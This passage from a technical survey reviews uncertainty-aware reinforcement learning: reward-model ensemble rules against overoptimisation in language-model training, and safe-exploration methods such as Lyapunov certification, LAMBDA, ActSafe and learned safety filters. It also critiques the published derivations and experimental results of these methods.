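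A second network predicts a Gaussian reward for every step. UA-PbRL draws a total reward from it, refines that draw using the comparisons and the Beta prior, and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between the two. But if the refinement arrives at a fixed target $g$, the average loss for a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ is

$$(g - \mu)^2 + s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = 0$. Xu and colleagues prove that the refinement converges to the same rewards from any starting point, so with enough refinement steps the printed loss should remove the very spread it is supposed to teach. They nevertheless found wider reward distributions in the risky part of a grid world. Dropout or incomplete refinement may preserve some spread.

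The policy maximises the CVaR of the total return. To keep this static objective consistent over time, the agent tracks a threshold, initially a low percentile of the return, and subtracts each reward it receives. Without discounting, an agent that starts with a threshold of 10 and earns 4 tries to avoid earning less than 6 in the rest of the episode.

The robot experiments measured reward and the number of time steps spent in a risky region, both on average and in the worst 10 of 100 episodes. The table gives results for two tasks, a simulated ant and a simulated swimmer, averaged over four training runs.

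| Method | Ant: average / worst-tenth reward | Ant: average risky steps | Swimmer: average / worst-tenth reward | Swimmer: average risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | −1,815 / −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 / −4,513 | 333 |
| Reward ensemble, risk-averse policy | −1,677 / −2,592 | 51 | −2,791 / −3,792 | 220 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2,061 / −2,577 | 44 | −2,711 / −3,856 | 252 |
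| UA-PbRL, average return | −1,768 / −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 / −4,070 | 231 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 / −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 / −3,498 | 114 |

UA-PbRL had the highest worst-tenth reward on both tasks and spent far less time in the risky regions. Replacing either the learned prior or the CVaR objective removed much of this benefit. Average reward was slightly lower than with an ordinary reward model. Results on three maze tasks were similar but varied widely between runs. In one maze, the worst-tenth reward was −16.6 with a standard deviation of 58.9.

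These tasks do not isolate uncertainty about the reward. Xu and colleagues created the risky regions by adding random noise to the robot's movements, and they kept the noise during testing. An agent that avoids these regions may be avoiding noisy dynamics, as 1R2R does. The simulated annotators also considered the number of risky steps, so their comparisons contained information about which regions to avoid.

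Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on comparisons that favoured the safer response. GPT-4o judged the answers to 280 test prompts, giving priority to safety, and preferred UA-PbRL's answers over those from ordinary RLHF. Their explanation is that harmful text is rare in the data, so its reward is uncertain and a cautious policy avoids it. By the same logic, the policy would also avoid a rare but excellent answer, and a common harmful answer would get no extra penalty.

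### Three rules for combining reward models

Language models simplify the problem in one respect, because the dynamics are known: the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Only the reward is uncertain. Given $K$ reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for a response, training needs a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, introduced three rules that later work still uses as a starting point:

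$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2.$$

Averaging the ensemble's scores reduces the effect of one member's overestimate but doesn't penalise disagreement between members. Worst-case optimisation uses only the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts $\lambda$ times the ensemble's variance $\hat\sigma^2$ from the average. In the study, these two pessimistic rules reduced reward overoptimisation with small ensembles, typically of three to ten members. The study left open which rule to prefer and how to choose $\lambda$.

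Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. An adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. The value of the response is

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\; \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}.$$

To solve this, define the tilted distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = -\beta \log\big(Q^*(r)/p(r)\big) - \beta\log C$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the expression in braces into

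$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C.$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is entropic risk with $b = 1/\beta$, applied to the uncertain reward of one response. As $\beta$ grows, distortion becomes too expensive and $\tilde r$ approaches the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, distortion becomes free and $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. For intermediate values, a series expansion begins

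$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3 = \mathbb{E}[(r-\mu)^3]$ measures skewness. For a Gaussian distribution everything after the variance term vanishes, which leaves the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues also speak of the adversary's budget, but penalizing the adversary's changes and limiting them to a fixed budget lead to different rules. With a budget of $\delta$, the adversary can lower a Gaussian's mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the deduction is proportional to the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation doubles this deduction but quadruples the one in the variance rule, which therefore penalizes the most uncertain responses much more heavily.

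### A response that divides the ensemble

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. The two low scores might come from the only models that detect an invented citation.

| Price $\beta$ | Weight the adversary puts on the low scores | Exact value | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
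| 0.25 | Nearly 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

When distortion is expensive, the two values almost agree. At $\beta = 1$ the variance rule is too lenient, because it ignores that the disagreement consists of a few very low scores. At $\beta = 0.25$ it goes far below −2, the lowest score that any member gave. (These figures divide by $K$ when computing the variance. Dividing by $K-1$, as Hahami and colleagues do, gives −0.22 and −4.49.)

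If the scores are reversed, so that eight members score a response −2 and two score it 2, the variance is still 2.56 and the variance rule with $\beta = 1$ still deducts 1.28. The exact formula deducts only 0.58, compared with 1.66 in the original case, because most of the ensemble already agrees on the low score.

A value below every member's score can be reasonable, because the ten scores may be a small sample from a wider distribution whose tail extends below −2. It can't be right if those scores are the only possibilities. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since a few scores give poor estimates of skewness and higher moments. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value when applied to a small sample. Fixing either problem requires more members or a justified assumption about the shape of the distribution.

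The choice of rule has a direct effect on the policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the adversary's price is also $\beta$, the multiplier becomes

$$e^{\tilde r/\beta} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the members' own multipliers. Averaging the scores gives their geometric mean instead. In the original example with $\beta = 1$, the members' multipliers are 7.4 and 0.14. Averaging the scores yields a multiplier of 3.3, while the pessimistic formula yields 0.63. Before rescaling, one policy more than triples the probability of the suspect response and the other cuts it by over a third.

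Hahami and colleagues present $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default because it follows from the KL penalty and needs no tuning. They also acknowledge that the KL penalty and the penalty on the adversary have different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal is convenient, but how far an engineer wants the policy to move doesn't indicate how accurate the reward model is. The default also requires a calibrated variance. If the ensemble understates its standard deviation by half, the deduction is a quarter of what it should be. Tuning $\lambda$ could partly compensate for this error.

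Their other derivation recommends the opposite of caution. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this over the uncertain reward, which gives

$$\tilde r = +\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Uncertainty now raises the value of a response. In the example, the multiplier would be the arithmetic mean, 5.9. The paper calls this the Bayesian-optimal choice when robustness is not a concern, but that holds only for this definition of optimality. A Bayesian who wants the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, would use the average score. Caution about uncertain rewards is therefore an additional choice, as it is for uncertain dynamics. The paper explains what each rule assumes, but it has no experiments to show which one trains the best policy.

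### Making uncertain responses expensive to reach

Instead of lowering the score of an uncertain response, a training method can make it more expensive for the policy to move towards that response. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty by the reward's estimated variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

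They state that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big(\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)\big)$, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk. The formula omits a term. Maximising the objective while keeping the probabilities summing to one gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \nu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

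where the constant $\nu(x)$ ensures the correct sum. If all variances were equal, $\nu(x)$ would disappear into the usual rescaling, but here each response divides it by a different variance.

The omission matters because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the reward's offset undetermined. For example, suppose two responses have equal scores and equal reference probabilities but variances of 1 and 4, and $\beta = 1$. The published formula gives the more certain response a probability of 82% if both score 2, but only 18% if both score −2, so it favours the less certain one when the scores are negative. The corrected formula gives the more certain response 74% in both cases. The objective is therefore sensible, and engineers who optimise it directly do not need the faulty formula.

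For the experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan attached ten linear heads to a frozen model with 2 billion parameters and trained them on about 50,000 comparisons. They used each head as the reward for four training runs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which gave 40 policies per method. In these runs, they weighted the KL penalty by the standard deviation instead of the variance. The policies added at most ten tokens to the openings of film reviews, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the results. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the penalty strength so that both methods moved the policies equally far from the reference policy.

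The reference policy scored 0.19 on average. Ordinary training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raised the score to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 across policies. Variance-aware training had a lower variance of 0.012, but it raised the score only to 0.22, losing four fifths of the gain from ordinary training.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that variance-aware training is less likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the reference. But if their measured scores are roughly normal, about 39% of variance-aware policies would fall below the reference's score of 0.19, compared with 27% of ordinary ones. Variance-aware training does help avoid very bad policies, since its 5th percentile is about 0.04, compared with −0.06 for ordinary training. The proof assumes that reward errors average to zero and are independent between responses, so it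 doesn't cover an error that all ensemble members share.

### A second test with more models

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) repeated the comparison with 80 policies per method and a wider range of models. They trained GPT-2 on the average score of a ten-member ensemble. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, they used a large language model as the reward model and prompted it for an interval that reflected how differently people would rate a text's aesthetic value.

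| Policy | Source of the reward | Variance across policies: ordinary / variance-aware | Share below the reference: ordinary / variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 / 0.04 | 48% / 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 18% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |
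| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 / 0.02 | 39% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |

This time, average scores were statistically indistinguishable for every pair, and on GPT-2 the cautious method scored slightly higher, at 0.34 against 0.31. The newer GPT-2 runs used the ensemble's average instead of a single head and weighted the penalty by the variance, so it isn't clear which change eliminated the earlier drop in average score.

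The six tests with prompted rewards are weak evidence about reward overoptimisation. Banerjee and colleagues drew each training reward at random from the interval and defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the errors average to zero and no response is systematically overrated. Training also had very little effect. If the scores are roughly normal, the shares in the table imply that ordinary PPO improved on the reference by less than 0.3 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

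The GPT-2 test has an independent judge and is more informative, but all its policies appear to have trained on the same ensemble average. If so, the differences between them come from randomness in training, not from different errors in the reward. The lower variance shows that the method makes training more repeatable, but it is less clear that the method protects against a wrong reward model.

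A further experiment by Banerjee and colleagues supports the idea that the method needs uncertainty to vary between responses. When they narrowed the range of possible rewards from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainties became more alike, and the ratio of the ordinary method's variance to the variance-aware method's fell from about 4.5 to 1.8. If the uncertainties were identical, the method would amount to an ordinary KL penalty.

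### Discounting uncertain scores within a group

Running an ensemble for every response can take too much compute in large-scale training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The method, UARM, uses the median as the score and the width of the interval between two quantiles as the uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* then adjusts the intervals on held-out data until they contain the observed reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

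UARM applies these intervals in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and gives each an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

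Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful response scores 8. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. The useful response then has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so training discourages the useful response.

UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $n_i$. It subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the variance $v$ of the true rewards, and uses

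$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8 for the bad response and 1 for the other three. The bad response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.63. The good response's advantage is still negative, at −0.19, because its score of 8 is below the unweighted mean of 9 that UARM uses. Training therefore still discourages the good response. A mean that gave uncertain scores less weight would fix this.

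UARM's printed formula for converting width to noise also looks wrong. For a Gaussian, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, but UARM divides the *full* width by 1.645. This doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. In the example, the average noise would exceed the group's variance, $v$ would drop to almost zero, and none of the four responses would have much influence on training.

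Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their only table of results covers prediction on fixed datasets. They measured how well each method predicted rewards on the half of the test samples about which it was most confident. On three datasets UARM explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Because each method used its own predictor and selected its own samples, a better result can come from better predictions as well as from better uncertainty estimates.

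These results suggest that UARM can identify reliable scores on ordinary test data. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online training to future work. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy's responses shift substantially.

### Can conservative training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution in one stage of training can worsen overoptimisation in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, using three values of $\beta$, the parameter that keeps the policy close to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models, using school mathematics problems whose answers they could check.

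Their damage measure divides the reward models' score and the true accuracy each by its starting value, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and sums the positive differences over training. The measured damage was 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$, so it was greatest after the most conservative initial training.

"Conservative" here means staying close to a reference policy. None of the runs penalised uncertainty about the reward, so the result is not evidence against the minimum, the variance rule or the entropic formula. The runs also differ in more than their initial training, because raising $\beta$ strengthens the penalty in the second stage as well.

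The pattern is uncertain, because three values in random order would rise steadily one time in six and Sahoo and colleagues give no error bars. Their damage measure may also have failed in the least conservative run, where the difference fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, since the formula would then divide by a constant of about $10^{-7}$. Any later correct answer would make the difference hugely negative and the measure would count no damage at that step, so the low figure of 31.1 could be an artefact.

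The proposed mechanism doesn't fit most of the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strong conservatism makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, where the models' errors are easier to exploit. But the variety of responses, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions before the second stage, and the paper's proof shows entropy rising with $\beta$. The most conservative version's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement among the reward models does fit the proposed mechanism, since it rose from 1.80 to 2.09 as $\beta$ increased.

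It is still plausible, as a narrower hypothesis, that a policy can stay close to its reference in one stage and then exploit the reward model used in the next, especially if the two stages reward different things. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more values of $\beta$, model families and tasks. A useful follow-up would hold the second-stage penalty fixed and compare average and pessimistic scores from the same ensemble.

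Tests with larger models are also needed, since the largest policy in any of these language-model experiments had 14 billion parameters. None of the experiments shows how leading laboratories train their own models. Pan and colleagues describe current reward models as giving a single score with no indication of its reliability, but this evidence doesn't establish whether any leading laboratory uses reward uncertainty in training.

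## Acting safely while still learning

An agent that acts in the real environment can reduce its epistemic uncertainty by collecting new data. The most informative data come from situations where this uncertainty is high, and some of those are dangerous. Seeking out such situations speeds up learning but may cause damage, while avoiding them all leaves the uncertainty in place.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

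One formula covers both attitudes. Write $\hat Q(a)$ for the estimated value of an action and $\sigma(a)$ for the epistemic standard deviation of that estimate. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$\hat Q(a) + k\,\sigma(a).$$

A positive $k$ makes the agent explore, and a negative $k$ makes it pessimistic, as in the offline methods. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 for certain, and a new one has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. At $k = 1$ the new action scores 6, so the agent tries it. At $k = -1$ it scores 2, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. If the new action is really worth 7, the agent learns this only at $k = 1$, because at $k = -1$ it never tries the action.

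A robot that has to improve without causing accidents needs both signs. Researchers usually separate the two goals with a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost function to the reward, for example a cost of 1 for every collision. The agent then looks for

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit on cost. The agent can now be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In both cases it adds the uncertainty to the estimate, because a pessimist expects costs to be high.

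The table shows three routes for a robot limited to one expected collision per episode. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, and $k$ is 1.

| Route | Estimated reward | Estimated collisions | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 5 ± 0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Unexplored hall | 4 ± 2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Unexplored staircase | 4 ± 4 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 8 | 1.5 |

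A robot that is optimistic about everything takes the staircase, while one that is pessimistic about everything stays in the corridor. A robot that is optimistic about some things and pessimistic about others avoids the staircase and enters the hall.

### Regions certified by a Gaussian process

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to return to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, after any exploratory action.

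They prove this with a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step under the policy lowers $v$ throughout the region where $v \le c$, a state that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the target.

The agent doesn't know the true next state, so it uses a Gaussian process with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the real dynamics stay within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean at every state $x$ and action $u$. A step then lowers $v$ whenever

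$$v\big(\mu(x,u)\big) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < v(x),$$

where $L_v$ limits how quickly $v$ can change from one state to another. Take a state with $v = 1$ from which the model predicts a next value of 0.8, with $L_v = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If $\sigma$ is 0.15, the next value could be as high as 1.1 and the step fails the test. If more data reduce $\sigma$ to 0.05, the upper bound falls to 0.9 and the step passes. A computer can check only finitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid and demands an extra margin to cover the gaps between grid points.

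Learning proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a policy that is safe in a small region around the target.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid state with $v \le c$ passes the test. These states form the certified region.
3. Among the actions whose worst plausible next state is still inside the region, try the one with the most uncertain outcome. This action may raise $v$ for a moment, because the policy can bring the state back afterwards.
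4. Add the measurement to the data, update the Gaussian process and the policy, and return to step 2.

The certified region lies inside the true safe region with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the dynamics have no random disturbances, the dynamics and the policy change smoothly, the confidence intervals hold everywhere at once, and the user supplies a Lyapunov function and a safe initial policy. A further theorem shows that the region grows as far as it could for an agent that knew the dynamics almost exactly inside its safe set. This theorem assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics has a norm, under the chosen kernel, below a bound that the user supplies in advance. Roughly, this means that the unknown part is no more irregular than the user has assumed.

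The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues tested drops the growth guarantee to make the computation feasible. They also fix $\beta$ at 2, because the theoretical value makes learning slow. With this setting, the interval contains the true value with high probability at any single state, but not at every state at once. If errors are normally distributed, it misses about 5% of the time, so on a large grid it could easily miss somewhere.

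On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, the method trained a small neural-network policy without ever letting the pendulum fall, even though its prior model assumed too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true safe region. The method cannot be applied directly to complex robots because its grid becomes too large. With 100 points per dimension, the pendulum's two dimensions need 10,000 points, and a 12-dimensional state would need $10^{24}$.

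### Constraints in a Bayesian world model

For robots that see through a camera, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, replace the Gaussian process with a recurrent state space model. Their agent, LAMBDA, solves

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\, J_r(\pi,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi,p') \le d,$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible dynamics. The most favourable model for reward and the least favourable for cost can be different models.

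LAMBDA approximates this set by sampling. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the network weights that a single training run passes through, which takes less computation and memory than an ensemble. It then draws several sets of weights, generates rollouts with each, and uses the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. A multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty. It starts from the previous value and moves with the violation,

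$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

so that costs above the limit make the penalty stronger and costs below it make the penalty weaker. Here $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment.

No theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is safe. Here As and colleagues assume that the true dynamics belong to the plausible set, but even then a handful of samples can miss bad cases. If the real environment were one more draw from the posterior, its cost would exceed the highest of five sampled costs one time in six.

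LAMBDA was tested on six Safety-Gym tasks, in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. The limit was a total cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows some unsafe steps. After one or two million steps of experience, LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison that met the limit on all six tasks, though it failed to learn to push the box. The model-free agents had trained for at least ten million steps. A version of LAMBDA that averaged over the sampled models, without optimism or pessimism, found policies that were less safe and earned less reward.

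These results are for the finished policy. During training, LAMBDA accumulated costs at a similar rate to the older methods. Yarden As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question and suggest that prior knowledge about which states are costly could help.

### Expanding the set of safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, take up that question. They point out that optimism about reward does not always produce the information an agent needs to become less cautious. Suppose the robot in the earlier table learns that the hall contains nothing of value. It returns to the corridor, although more time in the hall might have shown that the staircase is safe. ActSafe therefore begins with a phase in which the agent ignores the task and earns a reward for uncertainty alone:

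$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big].$$

$\mathcal M_n$ is the set of dynamics that remain plausible in episode $n$, $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty after the previous episode, and $T$ is the episode length. $\mathcal S_n$ is the set of policies that the agent can prove safe. A policy enters this set if it is close enough to one already in it. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and the highest plausible cost of a safe policy is 0.6. A neighbouring policy that could cost at most 0.3 more then qualifies. If more data lower the safe policy's highest plausible cost to 0.4, neighbouring policies that could cost up to 0.6 more also qualify. Once the set is large enough, the agent switches to maximising the task reward within it.

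With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise, a known cost function, at least one policy that is safe from the start, and a model whose confidence intervals always contain the true dynamics. A Gaussian process meets the last condition under the same bounded-norm assumption that Berkenkamp and colleagues use. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, the cost of an individual episode can still exceed it unless the limit is zero.

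The experiments with Gaussian processes agree with the theory. Over ten episodes on a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost. The same algorithm without pessimism violated the constraints, and so did an earlier exploration method. ActSafe later earned somewhat less reward than these two methods.

For camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent state space models, and most of the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Nothing ensures that the ensemble's predictions bracket the true dynamics, and a network with random weights can't identify a safe initial policy. As and colleagues therefore allow a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, in which violations do not count. They compare it to an early phase of supervised practice. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints far less often than its competitors on Safety-Gym and earned slightly less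 reward than LAMBDA. On three harder tasks that reward the robot only for success, it did much better than an agent that collected data by pursuing the reward directly, but exceeded the safety limit once.

### Filters that override the policy

A *safety filter* replaces a task policy's action with a safer one only when the action looks dangerous. The same filter can therefore work with different policies or with a human operator.

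Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build such a filter from a world model trained on camera images. A classifier assigns each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Leaving out discounting, the filter learns the value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

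where $z'$ is the next state after action $a$. This is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. A car three metres from a wall has a positive margin, but its value is negative if it needs five metres to stop. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its value. If the value is close to zero or below, a fallback policy, which always chooses the action with the highest value, takes over.

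The filter fails if the model invents a safe outcome. In one example, the training data never show a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model imagines the car driving in, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere in the next predicted image. A test of whether the *predicted state* looks familiar would miss this error, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the *transition*, using the disagreement within an ensemble given the current state and action. They then treat high uncertainty as a kind of failure by replacing the margin with

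$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty of the transition that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. With $\kappa = \epsilon = 1$, a state with a safe margin of 0.5 but an uncertainty of 1.2 gets −0.2 and counts as a failure. Because this margin enters the value function, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help drifting into unknown territory.

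Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. They calibrate on whole trajectories because successive transitions depend on one another. The method guarantees that a *familiar* transition falls below the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar transitions will be detected, since the calibration data contain none. For example, 40% of unfamiliar transitions could also fall below the threshold, and so be missed by the filter, without violating the guarantee.

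Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and with a real Franka robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm through a game of Jenga. They report that the filter detected danger early and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions, although the training data covered only some of the possible failures. The filter depends on latent disagreement, which Berger and colleagues found can miss errors that build up over long rollouts.

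### A filter that relaxes as the model improves

Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, retrains the filter as the agent gathers experience. Its *sufficiently certain set* contains the state-action pairs whose Infoprop entropy is below the single-step threshold. In each round, the algorithm fits an ensemble to all the data collected so far, trains a filter entirely inside this model, and then lets the task policy practise in the real environment under the filter's protection. The new data enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can allow more actions.

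The filter has to keep the agent inside a set of states that are both safe and certain. During training it receives a reward of 1 for every step inside this set and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for leaving it, which also ends the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is 100, and values range from −100 to 100. A value of 0 implies that, on average, at least 69 steps remain before the agent leaves the set. Many training rollouts start from states shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter has most to learn.

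To restrict the task policy, the filter draws a flat boundary through the space of actions and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It describes the boundary by a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1. An action $a$ is permitted if

$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}, \qquad b = \big(2\lVert u\rVert_2 - 1\big)\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

For a cart that accepts forces from −1 to 1, $u = 0.25$ permits every force above −0.5, while $u = 0.9$ permits only forces above 0.8. A longer vector $u$ makes the filter stricter, so a small penalty on its length discourages needless interference. The filter did not become reliable when Eisele and colleagues let it learn $w$ and $b$ directly.

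The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart has to reach a goal near the end of its track while keeping a pole within 24 degrees of upright. In the second, a two-legged walker has to move forward without falling or jumping too high. The walker can't correct an overly strong jump once it is in the air, so the filter has to intervene before take-off.

Averaged over ten training runs, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than every other method in the comparison. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run and earned the highest return of the safety-oriented methods. On the walker, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that penalises expected cost. An agent trained on Infoprop rollouts without a filter earned more on both tasks but ignored safety.

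The counts leave out the initial data, which came from noisy controllers without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of such data and the walker 4 million, a hundred times as many as the agent collects in one round of filtered practice. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same number of steps before counting began, but a real walking robot might fall many times in 4 million steps. Recorded data from an existing controller could replace this phase if it covers enough different actions.

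Dyna-SAuR does not guarantee safety in the real environment, because it depends on the model being accurate inside the certain set. Eisele and colleagues checked the accuracy of the models from the first five rounds on two slices of the cart's state space. Every state-action pair they tested inside the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01. The models were also accurate in a much larger area, so the threshold was stricter than necessary here.

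### When caution prevents learning

An agent that only maximises a pessimistic estimate never learns enough to stop being cautious, like the one that never tries the action worth 7. ActSafe's agent instead deliberately reduces uncertainty where it is safe to do so, and a theorem shows that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reachable safe policy after finitely many episodes. A policy is reachable if a series of small, safe changes leads to it. Suppose a robot is safe if it stops before a gap or jumps it at full speed, but falls in at any speed between. No such series leads from stopping to jumping, so the theorem does not cover the jump.

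The required number of episodes $n$ can also be very large. It has to satisfy

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\,\beta_n^4} \ge C\,\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2},$$

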